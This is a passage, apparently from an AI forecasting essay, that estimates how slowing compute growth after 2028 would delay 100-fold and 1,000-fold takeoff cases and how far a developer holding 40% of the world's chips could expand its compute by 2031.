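A slowdown after 2028 would come too late to affect the 100-fold case, but it would delay the 1,000-fold case by more than a year and a half. It would also mean slower compute growth during any takeoff that began later. By 2031, the world's stock of compute would be growing about 1.5-fold a year, or a little over 20% in six months. If the leading developer held 40% of the world's chips by then, acquiring all the rest plus six months of new production would only triple its compute.
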